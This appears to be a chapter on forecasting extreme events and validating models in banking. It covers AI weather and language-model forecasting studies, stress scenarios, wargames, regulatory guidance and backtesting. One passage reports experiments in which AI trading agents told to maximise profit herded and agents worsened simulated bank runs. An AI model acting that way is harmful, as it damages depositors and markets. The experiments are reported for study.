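Models newer than FourCastNet forecast cyclones better, though unevenly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the system behind WeatherNext 2, forecast a cyclone's position better than the European Centre's physics-based system for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. However, FGN underestimated the storms' peak winds, and the physics-based system came closer. This makes sense because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare, as Sun and colleagues point out, whereas extreme wind speeds are. AI models can also have trouble with rare paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on the average path but not on sudden turns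 like that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Weather researchers can make up for a lack of extreme events in their data by simulating them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. This produced a storm that turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data. Banks can invent crises just as easily, but they have no laws of physics to use in checking whether those crises are plausible.

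### Language models on events after their training

Asking a language model for a forecast as of 2007 doesn't test whether it could have predicted the 2008 crisis, because its training text describes what happened next. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research in which instructing models to ignore later events failed to reproduce real ignorance of them. A clean test therefore needs events that happened after the model was trained.

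Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight models with research tools on 287 yes-or-no questions written as of 1 July 2026, after all eight had been trained. One question asked whether UK economic growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6 percent first published for the first quarter. The models could search only news and web pages published before 1 July. Wang and colleagues scored each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

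GPT-6 Astra had the lowest average error, 0.173, which was 31 percent lower than always answering 50 percent would give. From memory alone, its error was 0.209. Fifty-four of the questions matched bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on future events. On these, the leading models did about as well as the market price after doing research, but every model did worse than the market without it.

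AI systems may also have caught up with the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasting, objects to comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) is probably more relevant to crises. It examined the benchmark's prediction-market questions and found that none of the 527 entrants reliably beat the market price supplied with each question. Matching the market is a strong result in normal conditions, but a system that did so in 2007 would have been as wrong as the market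 was.

Language models write bad forecasts as fluently as good ones, so readers have to judge how much to trust an answer by its stated probability. Wang and colleagues checked these probabilities by grouping similar ones and comparing each group with how often the events happened. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two were almost equally accurate. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show a gap of about 6 points by chance. Users could therefore have roughly trusted GPT-6 Astra's probabilities but not Claude Opus 5.5's, and they would have had no easy way to notice the difference from the answers.

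### Can a model read its way through a crisis?

The best argument for relying on a general-purpose model in a crisis is that it can read the news. A value-at-risk model uses only a bank's positions and past prices, so it reacts late. A language model with a search tool can find out that Lehman has failed on the day it happens and reason about who is owed money. In the credit-limit example, it could have flagged the airline as soon as the planes stopped flying.

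Wang and colleagues' results partly support this argument. All eight models scored better with research. Their average performance went from worse than a coin flip to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. In the successes that the researchers traced, the models stopped simply extrapolating the trend after they found decisive evidence, such as a central bank's split vote. Reading the news therefore does help remedy out-of-date data.

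Research helps much less when the published view is wrong. On 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, the eight models did worse on average than a coin flip both with and without research, and on 28 of these none of the eight beat it. If each model had failed independently on as many as 40 percent of the questions, all eight would have failed together on fewer than one question. Some outcomes surprise everybody, so this doesn't prove a shared flaw, but it means a second language model offers less protection than the number of vendors suggests. In one case, every published forecast of a film's opening weekend was too high. The models found those forecasts and repeated the mistake, treating the few dissenters as an unlikely extreme.

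In the summer of 2008, the Federal Reserve and most business forecasters expected growth in 2009, while some economists warned of much worse. An AI agent that had read everything available at the time would have had to side with the minority to do better than these institutions, and the film example suggests that current models tend not to.

The news is also harder to interpret in a crisis. Research helped little or did harm on questions about geopolitics, where Wang and colleagues think the coverage was mostly commentary and competing predictions. Seven of the 11 questions on which research misled the models were about finance. Several models also trusted a specific but unofficial report over a newer official statement. Always trusting the official source wouldn't solve this, since an authority trying to stop a bank run has good reason to sound reassuring.

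### Simulated crises

Because real crises are rare, some researchers have tested language models in simulated ones. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) asked models to forecast simulated worlds in which collapse was common. In 91 percent of these worlds, the treasury fell by more than 40 percent from its peak. More capable models made worse forecasts of the outcomes that could collapse, with a correlation of −0.50 between capability and forecast quality. This pattern did not appear for outcomes unlikely to collapse. One possible explanation is that more capable models are better at continuing a trend, which makes their forecasts worse when the trend breaks. The correlation rests on only 28 data points, so it is a reason to test new models for this weakness, not to assume they have it.

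In Hansen and Lee's laboratory trading game, AI agents herded less than people. Each trader gets a private hint about what an asset is worth and can see what earlier traders did, so it can follow either the hint or the crowd. The language models mostly followed the hint, but when Hansen and Lee told them to maximise profit, they could be induced to herd in situations where herding was profitable. AI agents did far more damage in Fu, Xu and Ren's bank-run simulations.

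These experiments can't show how often AI agents would cause a real run, because real depositors and traders don't face payoffs set by a researcher. They do suggest that an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions as well as on the underlying model. For example, a bank that tells its agent to protect the bank's money at all costs is in effect telling it to withdraw before others do.

### The missing track record

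Value-at-risk has performed badly in crises, but banks can learn from its record. A bank that uses a 250-day window today can see from 2008 that its estimate will lag by months in a crisis. No current language model has a comparable history, and none is likely to build one before it is replaced, because financial crises in any one country are usually decades apart and vendors replace their models every few months.

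Vendors can also change a model without giving it a new name. Suppose a bank tests a forecasting agent in January, and in March the vendor reduces how much the agent reads before it answers, to save money. Across the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested, the gain from research closely tracked the number of pages a model read per question, but not its accuracy from memory. The change would therefore probably make the forecasts worse, but the answers would look the same, and the bank would still be relying on its January results. A new refusal to answer would be easier to notice, but a bank might first encounter it during a crisis such as a coup. GPT-6 Astra and its sister model GPT-6 Sol declined to answer some of the test questions, mostly political ones.

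### What carries over to institutions

AI models used in banks and hospitals probably err in the same direction as those in the weather studies. Models trained on milder conditions tend to forecast milder conditions than actually occur, and their average scores don't reveal this. The size of the errors doesn't carry over, and they are likely to be larger in finance. Weather researchers had more than 160,000 heat records from a single year, whereas there have been few financial crises worldwide since 1970. Forecasts can also change the course of a financial crisis, but they don't affect a heatwave.

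The success of language models at reading the news carries over best to questions that the news covers. A central bank estimating how a war will affect oil prices next month is well placed to benefit, but the credit officers with 2,400 recommendations to review are not, because most of the firms on their list never appear in the news. A model could still apply general news to these firms, for example by identifying which ones depend on air travel, but Wang and colleagues found that models tended to make mistakes at this step, when they applied a correct fact about one case to a different one. Their questions also had answers within months, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts two or three years ahead, which central banks need to set interest rates.

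Any institution that builds its own models can copy the cyclone experiment. A bank can remove 2008 and 2020 from its loan records, refit its default model, and check its forecasts for those years. If the forecasts are wrong but their stated uncertainty is no larger than usual, the bank has learned that the model may fail without warning in the next crisis, which an average error could not have shown. The bank can't run this test on a language model it rents, because it can't remove 2008 from the training text.

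## Validating a model before it is used

Refitting a bank's default model without data from 2008 and 2020 is one part of validation. The full process starts before anyone runs a test and ends with a decision about who may use the model and for what. The credit-limit system from the earlier example shows how the steps fit together.

### From inventory to approval

The bank first enters the system in its inventory, a register of the models it uses or is developing, with their purposes, owners and known weaknesses. In October 2025, Bank of England supervisors told firms that they had found inventories listing AI models as low in complexity when the firm's own policy rated all such models as at least medium. Such errors matter because a model with a low rating usually gets a light review.

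Banks next rank their models by importance, since no bank can examine every model equally closely. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, a model's importance, or materiality, depends on its purpose and on how much the bank relies on its output to make decisions. A system that sets limits on $20 billion of lending ranks well above one that predicts demand in the staff canteen. Banks should also consider models together. If ten national branches each use the same model on $2 billion of loans, every branch might rate it as minor, although $20 billion of the bank's loans depend on the same assumptions.

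Validators then review the concept and the data. They ask whether the design suits the intended use, what it leaves out, and whether the data represent the cases the system will handle. Suppose the credit-limit system was trained on payment records from 2012 to 2019. A validator could notice that the records contain no recession and that the system has no information about a customer's line of business, so it can't distinguish an airline from a bakery. No test on those records would reveal the problem with the airline, because the airline always paid on time. Of all the steps, this review is the most likely to find a weakness that has not yet caused an error.

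The developers then test the system on later data. They fit it to the records for 2012 to 2017 and use it to predict defaults in 2018 and 2019. If it predicts 200 defaults and 210 occur, it has done well, at least for two years much like the six before them.

The validators then set limits on the system's use. They might approve it for firms with at least three years of payment history but forbid using it to decide whose credit to cut this week. The limits are more useful if they also state the range of conditions in the data, for example that no year had more than 6 percent of customers paying late. If 60 percent then pay late, an officer who has read the limits will know that the system's data don't cover these conditions.

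Finally, someone other than the builders approves the model. US regulators accept that "an urgent business need" may require a bank to use a model before validation is complete. In that case they suggest telling users about its limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Such a need is most likely to arise in a crisis. A bank whose loan-default model broke down in March 2020 would have wanted a new one within weeks, when it had almost no data to check it against. The exception is sensible, but banks will tend to use it when models are hardest to check, so it would help to validate a spare model beforehand.

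### Effective challenge

A review can follow a checklist without being critical. The US regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people with three qualities: the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get a model changed. A validator who knows statistics but not lending might never think of the airline. One whose bonus depends on launching the system might ask about the airline but accept a vague answer. A junior validator might insist on a proper answer in a report that nobody acts on.

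A challenge to a model needs someone who has to answer it, with new analysis if necessary, before the work goes forward. The challenger's seniority isn't enough. Alan Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve in 2005, but his question about house prices that year didn't change the staff's view.

To support validators' independence, the 2011 US guidance suggested tying their pay to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their reviews were, according to the law firm memo Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The 2026 version kept the principle of independence but dropped the suggestion about pay.

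For AI systems, expertise is often the scarcest of the three. A validator who doesn't understand a system can approve or block it, but can't challenge it effectively. At Bank of England roundtables with financial firms in late 2025, participants said their risk teams were cautious about AI, partly because the teams lacked people with the right skills, and that this caution could delay new systems. They disagreed about whether it was excessive.

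### Why tests on past data pass too easily

Developers often test a model by cross-validation. They shuffle the records, divide them into, say, five equal parts, fit the model to four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has served as the test. The method assumes that the records are independent and that the data are stationary, meaning that the same patterns hold throughout. Bank of England supervisors warned that these assumptions often fail for AI models.

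Suppose the earlier bank with 1,000 customers has ten years of records. In each of the first nine years, which were normal, 20 of 40 late payers defaulted. In the tenth, the year of the shutdown, 60 of 600 did. The bank fits a model that estimates only one number, the chance that a late payer defaults.

| Test | Model's estimate | Actual rate in the test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on all ten years, shuffled | 25 percent | 25 percent | Passes |
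| Fit to years 1–7, test on years 8–9 | 50 percent | 50 percent | Passes |
| Fit to years 1–9, test on year 10 | 50 percent | 10 percent | Fails |

The model gets a perfect result on the shuffled test even though it is wrong in all ten years, because 25 percent is too low for the first nine and too high for the tenth. Testing on later data is better practice, but the model also passes that test if the later years are calm. Only the third test exposes the failure, and the bank can't run it until the crisis has happened.

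If the developers added the unemployment rate as an input, the model could learn that late payment means much less when unemployment is high, and its shuffled score would improve. But each fit would use four-fifths of the crisis records, so the test would measure how well the model had learned that crisis, which is a poor guide to how it would perform in the next one.

The test data may also be too clean. The supervisors noted that firms often test models on well-curated data and then use them in noisy, changing or hostile conditions. In a crisis, companies file their accounts late or not at all, and the ones with missing accounts are probably in the most trouble. A tester who removes incomplete records never sees how the model handles them.

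### Explanations that mislead

If a model is too complex to read, validators can use explanation methods to try to find out what it has learned. Two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. They could in principle replace part of the concept review, since a validator who learns that the system depends almost entirely on late payment can ask what happens when healthy firms pay late.

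When inputs are correlated, past data may not distinguish between models that would behave differently in a crisis. Suppose late payment and heavy overdraft use have always occurred together. One model gives a firm 10 points of risk for paying late and ignores the overdraft, while another gives 5 points for each. Both score every troubled firm on record at 10. In a shutdown, a healthy firm pays late because its customers have, but doesn't use its overdraft. The first model scores it at 10 and the second at 5.

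A validator would like to use an explanation method to find out which model the bank has. Many of these methods change one input while leaving the others alone, so they test the model on firms that pay late but have not used their overdrafts. The data contain no such firms, and a complex model's predictions for them are close to arbitrary. In research presented with the October 2025 findings, Bank of England staff applied three explanation methods to several types of model, using data for which they knew the true importance of each input. One of the resulting rankings placed the 36th most important input second.

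The supervisors concluded that using these methods on an AI model is likely to mislead. That may be too sweeping, because some versions allow for correlation between inputs, and even a rough ranking of inputs can lead to a good question. But a ranking is weak grounds for approving a model, especially because inputs that normally move together may stop doing so in a crisis. The supervisors also suggested that a simpler technique may be better when an AI model is only slightly more accurate.

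### Vendors and updates

A bank that rents a model may not be able to see how it works. The US regulators acknowledge that vendors may withhold the code, data or method. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, takes a similar position in its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). It accepts that vendors have no duty to disclose proprietary information, but expects banks to get enough documentation to validate their own use of the model. That might mean a description of the data and results by industry for a credit-scoring product, but no plausible document would let a bank predict how a general-purpose language model will behave in a bank run.

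Models also change after approval. Suppose a default model recalibrates itself every week, each time raising its estimates by 1 percent, and the bank's policy requires new tests only after a change of more than 5 percent. No single update triggers a test, but after a year the estimates have risen by an untested 68 percent (1.01^52 ≈ 1.68). The UK authority therefore expects banks to control accumulated small changes as well as large ones. Some firms replied that automatically recalculating performance tests after each recalibration would take too much computing power for certain models, such as those used in algorithmic trading.

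Generative systems have more parts that can change. A system that drafts credit memos may combine a vendor's language model, a search tool, a document database and the bank's own instructions. If each changes four times a year on separate dates, the system changes about every three weeks, so a two-month validation is out of date before it ends. For this reason, members of the AI Consortium, a group of industry experts that UK regulators convene, recommended testing both the whole system and its separate parts, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

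Several firms at the Bank of England roundtables thought that traditional validation could not continue in its current form. They no longer considered it workable to understand how a complex model turns inputs into outputs, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and restricting what the whole system does. This is a reasonable response to opaque models, and probably the only practical one for language models. Its drawback in a crisis is that outcome tests cover only the conditions testers supply, whereas understanding how a model works lets a validator reason about conditions nobody has seen.

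### Stress scenarios

Testers can use a stress scenario to check a model under conditions it hasn't seen. They invent a crisis, translate it into the model's inputs and examine the outputs. For the credit-limit system, they could take last month's payment records, mark thousands of healthy firms as late payers and run the nightly update. They would find far more recommended changes than the officers could review, and an airline whose limit hadn't moved. The bank could learn both facts before a crisis, without knowing which firms would really have defaulted.

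An invented crisis has no known outcome, so testers who want to measure a model's accuracy have to assume how many firms default, and the test then compares the model with their assumption. Scenarios work better for catching outputs that no reasonable assumption would justify, such as a credit limit that rises when a firm's sales fall to zero, or a margin of error that stays narrow when the inputs are far outside anything in the data.

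Replaying a real crisis is a weak test of a language model, even if testers change the names and dates, because the model may still recognise Lehman Brothers under another name. An invented crisis avoids this problem, although the people who write it probably model it on real ones.

### Wargames

In a wargame, teams of people play the parties involved and react to one another and to the system under test, whereas a written scenario doesn't respond to what the model does. One team could run the bank. Another could play its customers, who notice that credit limits fall after late payments and rush to draw all their credit before the next update. The system then treats the jump in borrowing as a sign of distress and cuts limits further. A third team could play rival banks that use the same vendor, while the organisers cut off the data feed at noon.

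Members of the AI Consortium cautioned in June 2026 against forecasting specific outcomes of AI-driven contagion, and suggested using wargames to explore how systems might fail. They also saw wargames as an alternative where it isn't practical for a person to review each output, because testers can find out beforehand how a system handles novel or unexpected data. Several compared this with cybersecurity, where firms hire people to attack their own systems. Wargames can help find weaknesses in the same way, but they may not prove that a weakness exists, as a successful break-in does. A simulated bank run may spiral only because the players panicked more readily than real depositors would.

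Consortium members also thought that testing for contagion could require several firms to take part, since a bank testing alone can only guess how other firms' systems would react. A supervisor could bring the firms together and let each test against the others' actual systems without revealing how those systems work.

### What a pass can show

Suppose the system passes all 60 scenarios that the bank has devised. If those were a random sample of the crises it will face, the bank could be about 95 percent confident that it would fail in fewer than 5 percent of them, because a system that failed in 5 percent would pass all 60 with a probability of only

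0.95^60 ≈ 0.05

But people wrote those scenarios, and they could write only what they had imagined. Suppose that half of future crises resemble something on the list. The chance of failure in the next crisis is then at most

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × f

where f is the failure rate in crises that nobody imagined. Since f could be anything from 0 to 1, this upper limit could be as low as 2.5 percent or as high as 52.5 percent. Adding 600 more scenarios of the same kinds would shrink the first term almost to nothing and leave the second unchanged.

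Passing a crisis scenario means less each time a bank reuses it. Developers who know the scenarios will adjust the model until it passes, so the scenarios effectively become training data. Validators can slow this by keeping some scenarios secret and writing new ones every year. A failure is more informative than a pass, since one is enough to show that something needs fixing or that the bank should restrict the model's use.

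### The US rules

US regulators issued their first comprehensive guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, in 2011, partly in response to the 2008 financial crisis. It asked banks to review every model at least once a year and to have contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable, and it gave boards specific duties. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced it with SR 26-2, which sets no fixed schedule for validation and no longer explicitly asks for vendor contingency plans.

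SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It does not cover generative or agentic AI. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the OCC promised that the three agencies would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there was no sign of it by November. The agencies had made much the same request in March 2021, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021). In September 2026 they held a separate consultation on the risks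 of relying on outside suppliers, and it may affect vendor models.

The OCC partly filled the gap in November 2026 with a framework for its own examiners, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The name comes from an executive order that uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems that outperform people. The OCC suggests that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments, which SR 26-2 would not count as a model, may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

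According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to systems that give varying answers or change continuously. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which addresses the problem of relying on averages. But the framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Bank lawyers will presumably still read it closely because examiners will use it.

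### The UK and Canada

The UK authority published its principles, SS1/23, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They apply only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Their definition of a model is broader than the one in the US guidance and includes systems with qualitative outputs, such as product recommendations. Banks may also have to apply parts of the framework to complex rule-based systems that matter to their business.

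When the authority asked whether the principles were enough for AI, the 11 firms and other respondents that answered broadly agreed that they were. By late 2025, firms were telling the Bank of England that traditional validation would not last as generative and agentic AI spread. They still supported SS1/23, which several called pragmatic, and most didn't want detailed rules for AI. These views are consistent if firms value the freedom to replace the old methods themselves.

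Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. It applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning.

| Regime | Whom it is for | AI | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 11-7 (2011–2026) | Banks; no size threshold at the Federal Reserve or OCC | Written before generative AI | Formally non-binding, but tied to supervisory expectations |
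| US, SR 26-2 (2026) | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets | Included, except generative and agentic | No criticism for non-compliance alone |
| US, OCC framework (2026) | OCC examiners | Mainly generative and agentic | Sets no expectations for banks |
| UK, SS1/23 (2023) | Firms that use their own models to calculate capital | Included | Supervisory expectations |
| Canada, E-23 (2025) | Federally regulated financial institutions | Included | Supervisory expectations from May 2027 |

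### Lighter rules and their critics

The case for lighter rules starts from the failures of validation described above. The American Banker opinion column *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that validating such tools before use is nearly impossible because their behaviour, inputs and uses keep changing. If so, a rule requiring validation would lead banks either to produce paperwork or to go without AI, which is also risky. Attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's software without validating anything first, so a bank that spends six months validating its defences may be less safe. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, had already made a milder version of this case in its *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP-TECH-2025-0067* (2025), which asked for an approach centred on risk and innovation and for regulators to improve their staff's knowledge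 of AI.

Critics reply that the regulators removed a framework without replacing it. A second column, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly, but blames the losses of 2008 partly on too little independent challenge of models. It adds that when several agents work in sequence, one agent's error becomes the next one's input, which rules for individual models never covered. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to scrap policies that make it harder to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

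In practice, supervision hasn't stopped. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have published questions and risk tiers that their examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, thinks examiners already have some of the tools they need (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026).

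Neither column offers evidence that closely validated models did better in a crisis than others, so the dispute is mostly about incentives. Of the 2026 changes, losing the annual review probably matters little in a crisis, because one that develops in days would usually fall between yearly checks and could hit a bank that had recently passed. Losing the explicit request for vendor contingency plans matters more, since a bank whose rented model fails or disappears needs a substitute the same day.

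The promise not to criticise non-compliance may weaken effective challenge inside banks. Under the old guidance, a validator who wanted to delay a profitable model could warn that examiners would object. That argument is now harder to make unless the validator can show that the model is unsafe, which is usually impossible for a crisis that hasn't happened. A bank can itself restore validators' standing by giving them the power to withhold approval, but it is most likely to do so if its managers already take the risk seriously.

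## Detecting a breakdown and suspending the model

A crisis can begin the week after validators approve a model, so the institution needs a signal that the model may be failing, a threshold for that signal that managers set in advance as a trigger, and a required response. In the credit-limit example, the validators recorded that no year in the system's data had more than 6 percent of customers paying late. The bank could make 6 percent a trigger. If the share rises above it, the system stops changing limits, and officers keep the previous day's limits until someone has reviewed the model.

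Any of these steps can be missing. Bank of England supervisors said in October 2025 that firms usually set the frequency of monitoring by a model's importance, but that their policies mostly contained no numerical limits. A bank without such limits might find on schedule that 60 percent of its customers had paid late and still have to decide whether that was a problem.

### How soon errors appear

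A bank learns within a day whether a loss exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR), but other institutions wait much longer to find out whether a model was right.

| What the model estimates | When the outcome arrives | What staff can watch sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's possible trading loss | The next day | Market volatility during the day |
| Whether a patient will develop sepsis | Hours or days later | The number of alerts |
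| Whether a borrower will default within a year | Up to 12 months later | Payment records and the mix of customers |
| Economic growth next year | A year or more later | Errors in forecasts for the current quarter |

Lenders usually count a customer as in default after three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). Even the quickest default therefore takes about three months to show up. A lender that expects five of 100 new customers to default within a year can't fully check that estimate until the year is over. Growth forecasts can take even longer to check, because statisticians may revise the outcome for years afterwards, as they did after 2008.

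### Watching the inputs

If outcomes are slow, a lender can at least check whether its current customers resemble the ones in the model's data. The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The lender sorts customers into groups, compares each group's share now with its share when the developers built the model, and adds up over all the groups:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

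Suppose half of a lender's customers used to rent their homes and half owned them, and now 80 percent rent. The index is

(0.8 − 0.5) × ln(0.8/0.5) + (0.2 − 0.5) × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.14 + 0.27 ≈ 0.42

Lenders conventionally treat a PSI below 0.1 as no real change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything above 0.25 as a substantial one, so 0.42 would set off the alarm. In the earlier example of the bank with 1,000 customers, the share paying late jumped from 4 to 60 percent. That gives a PSI of 2.0, eight times the alarm level, months before the bank could count defaults.

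The index measures change, which may be harmless. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for marketing purposes. A model that treats more than two recent credit checks as a warning sign then scores many customers as riskier, although nothing about them has changed. The opposite mistake is more dangerous in a crisis. Households squeezed by inflation may keep up their payments for some months, so the index stays low while their ability to pay gets worse. The index would also have missed the airline that paid every bill on time until it collapsed. Changes in different inputs can also cancel out in the average predicted default rate, so a lender has to check every input separately.

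The 0.25 PSI threshold has little statistical justification. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) describes a simulated shift for which the average PSI was above 0.25, yet 27.5 percent of the simulated data sets scored below that threshold. But du Pisanie and colleagues point out that conventional significance tests flag changes too small to matter when samples are very large.

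Checking more often makes the PSI noisier because each check covers fewer applicants. If a lender sorts 50 new applicants a day into ten equal groups, the PSI will exceed 0.25 on more than one day in five even if the applicant pool has not changed. A lender that wants a daily signal needs far more applicants, a higher threshold, or fewer groups.

### Checking the stated margin of error

Conformal prediction, a method for attaching a margin of error to any model's forecasts, gives staff something else to monitor. Suppose a bank's model forecasts how much cash each business customer will need next month. The bank ranks the model's errors on 99 past cases that the developers did not use to build it, and finds that the 90th smallest error is $2 million. It then reports each new forecast as a range of plus or minus $2 million.

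That range will contain the true figure at least 90 percent of the time if the new case comes from the same conditions as the 99 old ones. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the smallest 90. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is bad, although a bad model's range will be very wide.

In a crisis, the new error will probably be one of the largest, so it is no longer equally likely to take any rank. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and suddenly double in size. The range that used to contain the truth 90 percent of the time would then contain it about 59 percent of the time. The bank can detect this by checking coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their ranges. If the 90 percent guarantee still held and the errors were independent, 80 or fewer of 100 outcomes would fall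 inside their ranges only about once in 500 tries.

Some versions of the method widen the range after every miss, which brings average coverage back towards 90 percent over time. Like the faster VaR models, they can't adjust to a jump until they have missed it. The coverage check also needs outcomes, so it suits a cash forecast that the bank can test after a month much better than a prediction of defaults.

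### The Basel traffic light

The oldest numerical trigger in wide use is the traffic-light test for VaR models. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced it in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each quarter, a bank counts the exceptions (days when its loss exceeded its VaR) over the last 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone (called amber in newer versions), and ten or more in the red zone.

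The next table is derived from the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which assumes that exceptions are independent. Each row shows a 99 percent VaR model with a different true exception rate.

| True rate of exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (accurate) | 89.2 percent | 10.8 percent | less than 0.1 percent |
| 2 percent | 43.9 percent | 53.1 percent | 3.0 percent |
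| 3 percent | 12.8 percent | 65.1 percent | 22.1 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.5 percent | 19.0 percent | 80.5 percent |

An accurate model leaves the green zone about 11 percent of the time by chance, while a model with twice the stated rate of exceptions stays green about 44 percent of the time. No single threshold avoids both mistakes, so the Committee chose three zones.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common bad models are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a 2 percent rate of exceptions and the rest are accurate. About 56 of the bad models will leave the green zone, but so will about 97 of the accurate ones, so nearly two thirds of the alarms will be false. The Committee dealt with this by raising the capital requirement for a bank whose model is in the yellow zone unless the bank can demonstrate that the model is sound.

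The test is also slow, even though outcomes arrive every day. In the earlier example, the portfolio's volatility doubled overnight and its VaR was based on a 250-day window. If the bank had no exceptions in the calm period, it should expect its fifth about 55 trading days (eleven weeks) after the change. By then the VaR has partly adjusted to the higher volatility, so exceptions become less frequent, and the bank should expect its tenth about nine months after the change.

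Part of the problem is that the traffic light test ignores timing. An accurate model has five or more exceptions in a year fairly often, but the chance of five in a given week is one in 10 billion, and the test treats both cases alike. Nieppola saw little reason for firms to use it for their own checks when more powerful tests exist, including some that detect clusters of exceptions. Nieppola also recommended testing at lower confidence levels. A 95 percent VaR should produce five times as many exceptions as a 99 percent one, so a fault becomes visible sooner.

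### Why the penalties bite in a crisis

The penalty for exceptions is a larger multiplier in the capital formula. Under the US rule in force in 2020, a bank added its VaR to its stressed VaR and multiplied the sum by 3 if it had four exceptions or fewer, by 3.4 if it had five, and by up to 4 if it had ten or more.

Suppose a bank's VaR is $20 million and its stressed VaR is $60 million, so it needs 3 × $80 million, or $240 million of capital. A crisis doubles the ordinary VaR to $40 million, which raises the requirement to $300 million. If the crisis also causes ten exceptions, the multiplier rises to 4 and the requirement to $400 million. The penalty adds $100 million, more than the $60 million from the rise in measured risk.

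The bank has to find this capital just after losing money. It can issue new shares while their price is low, or it can shrink its positions by selling into a falling market alongside every other bank with the same problem. Regulators call a rule procyclical if it tightens in bad times and so makes them worse.

The Basel Committee anticipated the difficulty in 1996 and asked banks to sort their exceptions by cause. One category was basic mistakes, such as a program that divides by 250 when it should divide by 225. Another was markets that moved more than any model would have predicted, and the Committee had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". It also accepted that a major change in markets could cause ten exceptions with the same origin, in which case a supervisor might only require the bank to update its model quickly. But it reserved this leniency for the most extraordinary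 circumstances, and otherwise insisted on an automatic increase for banks in the red zone.

### The relief of 2020

March 2020 met that standard. The S&P 500 fell 12 percent on its worst day, twice the loss on a one-in-100 bad day during 2007–2009. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a Federal Reserve staff note, reports that nine of the largest US banks had a total of 57 exceptions in the first quarter. That is 6.3 per bank, about ten times as many as accurate models would produce.

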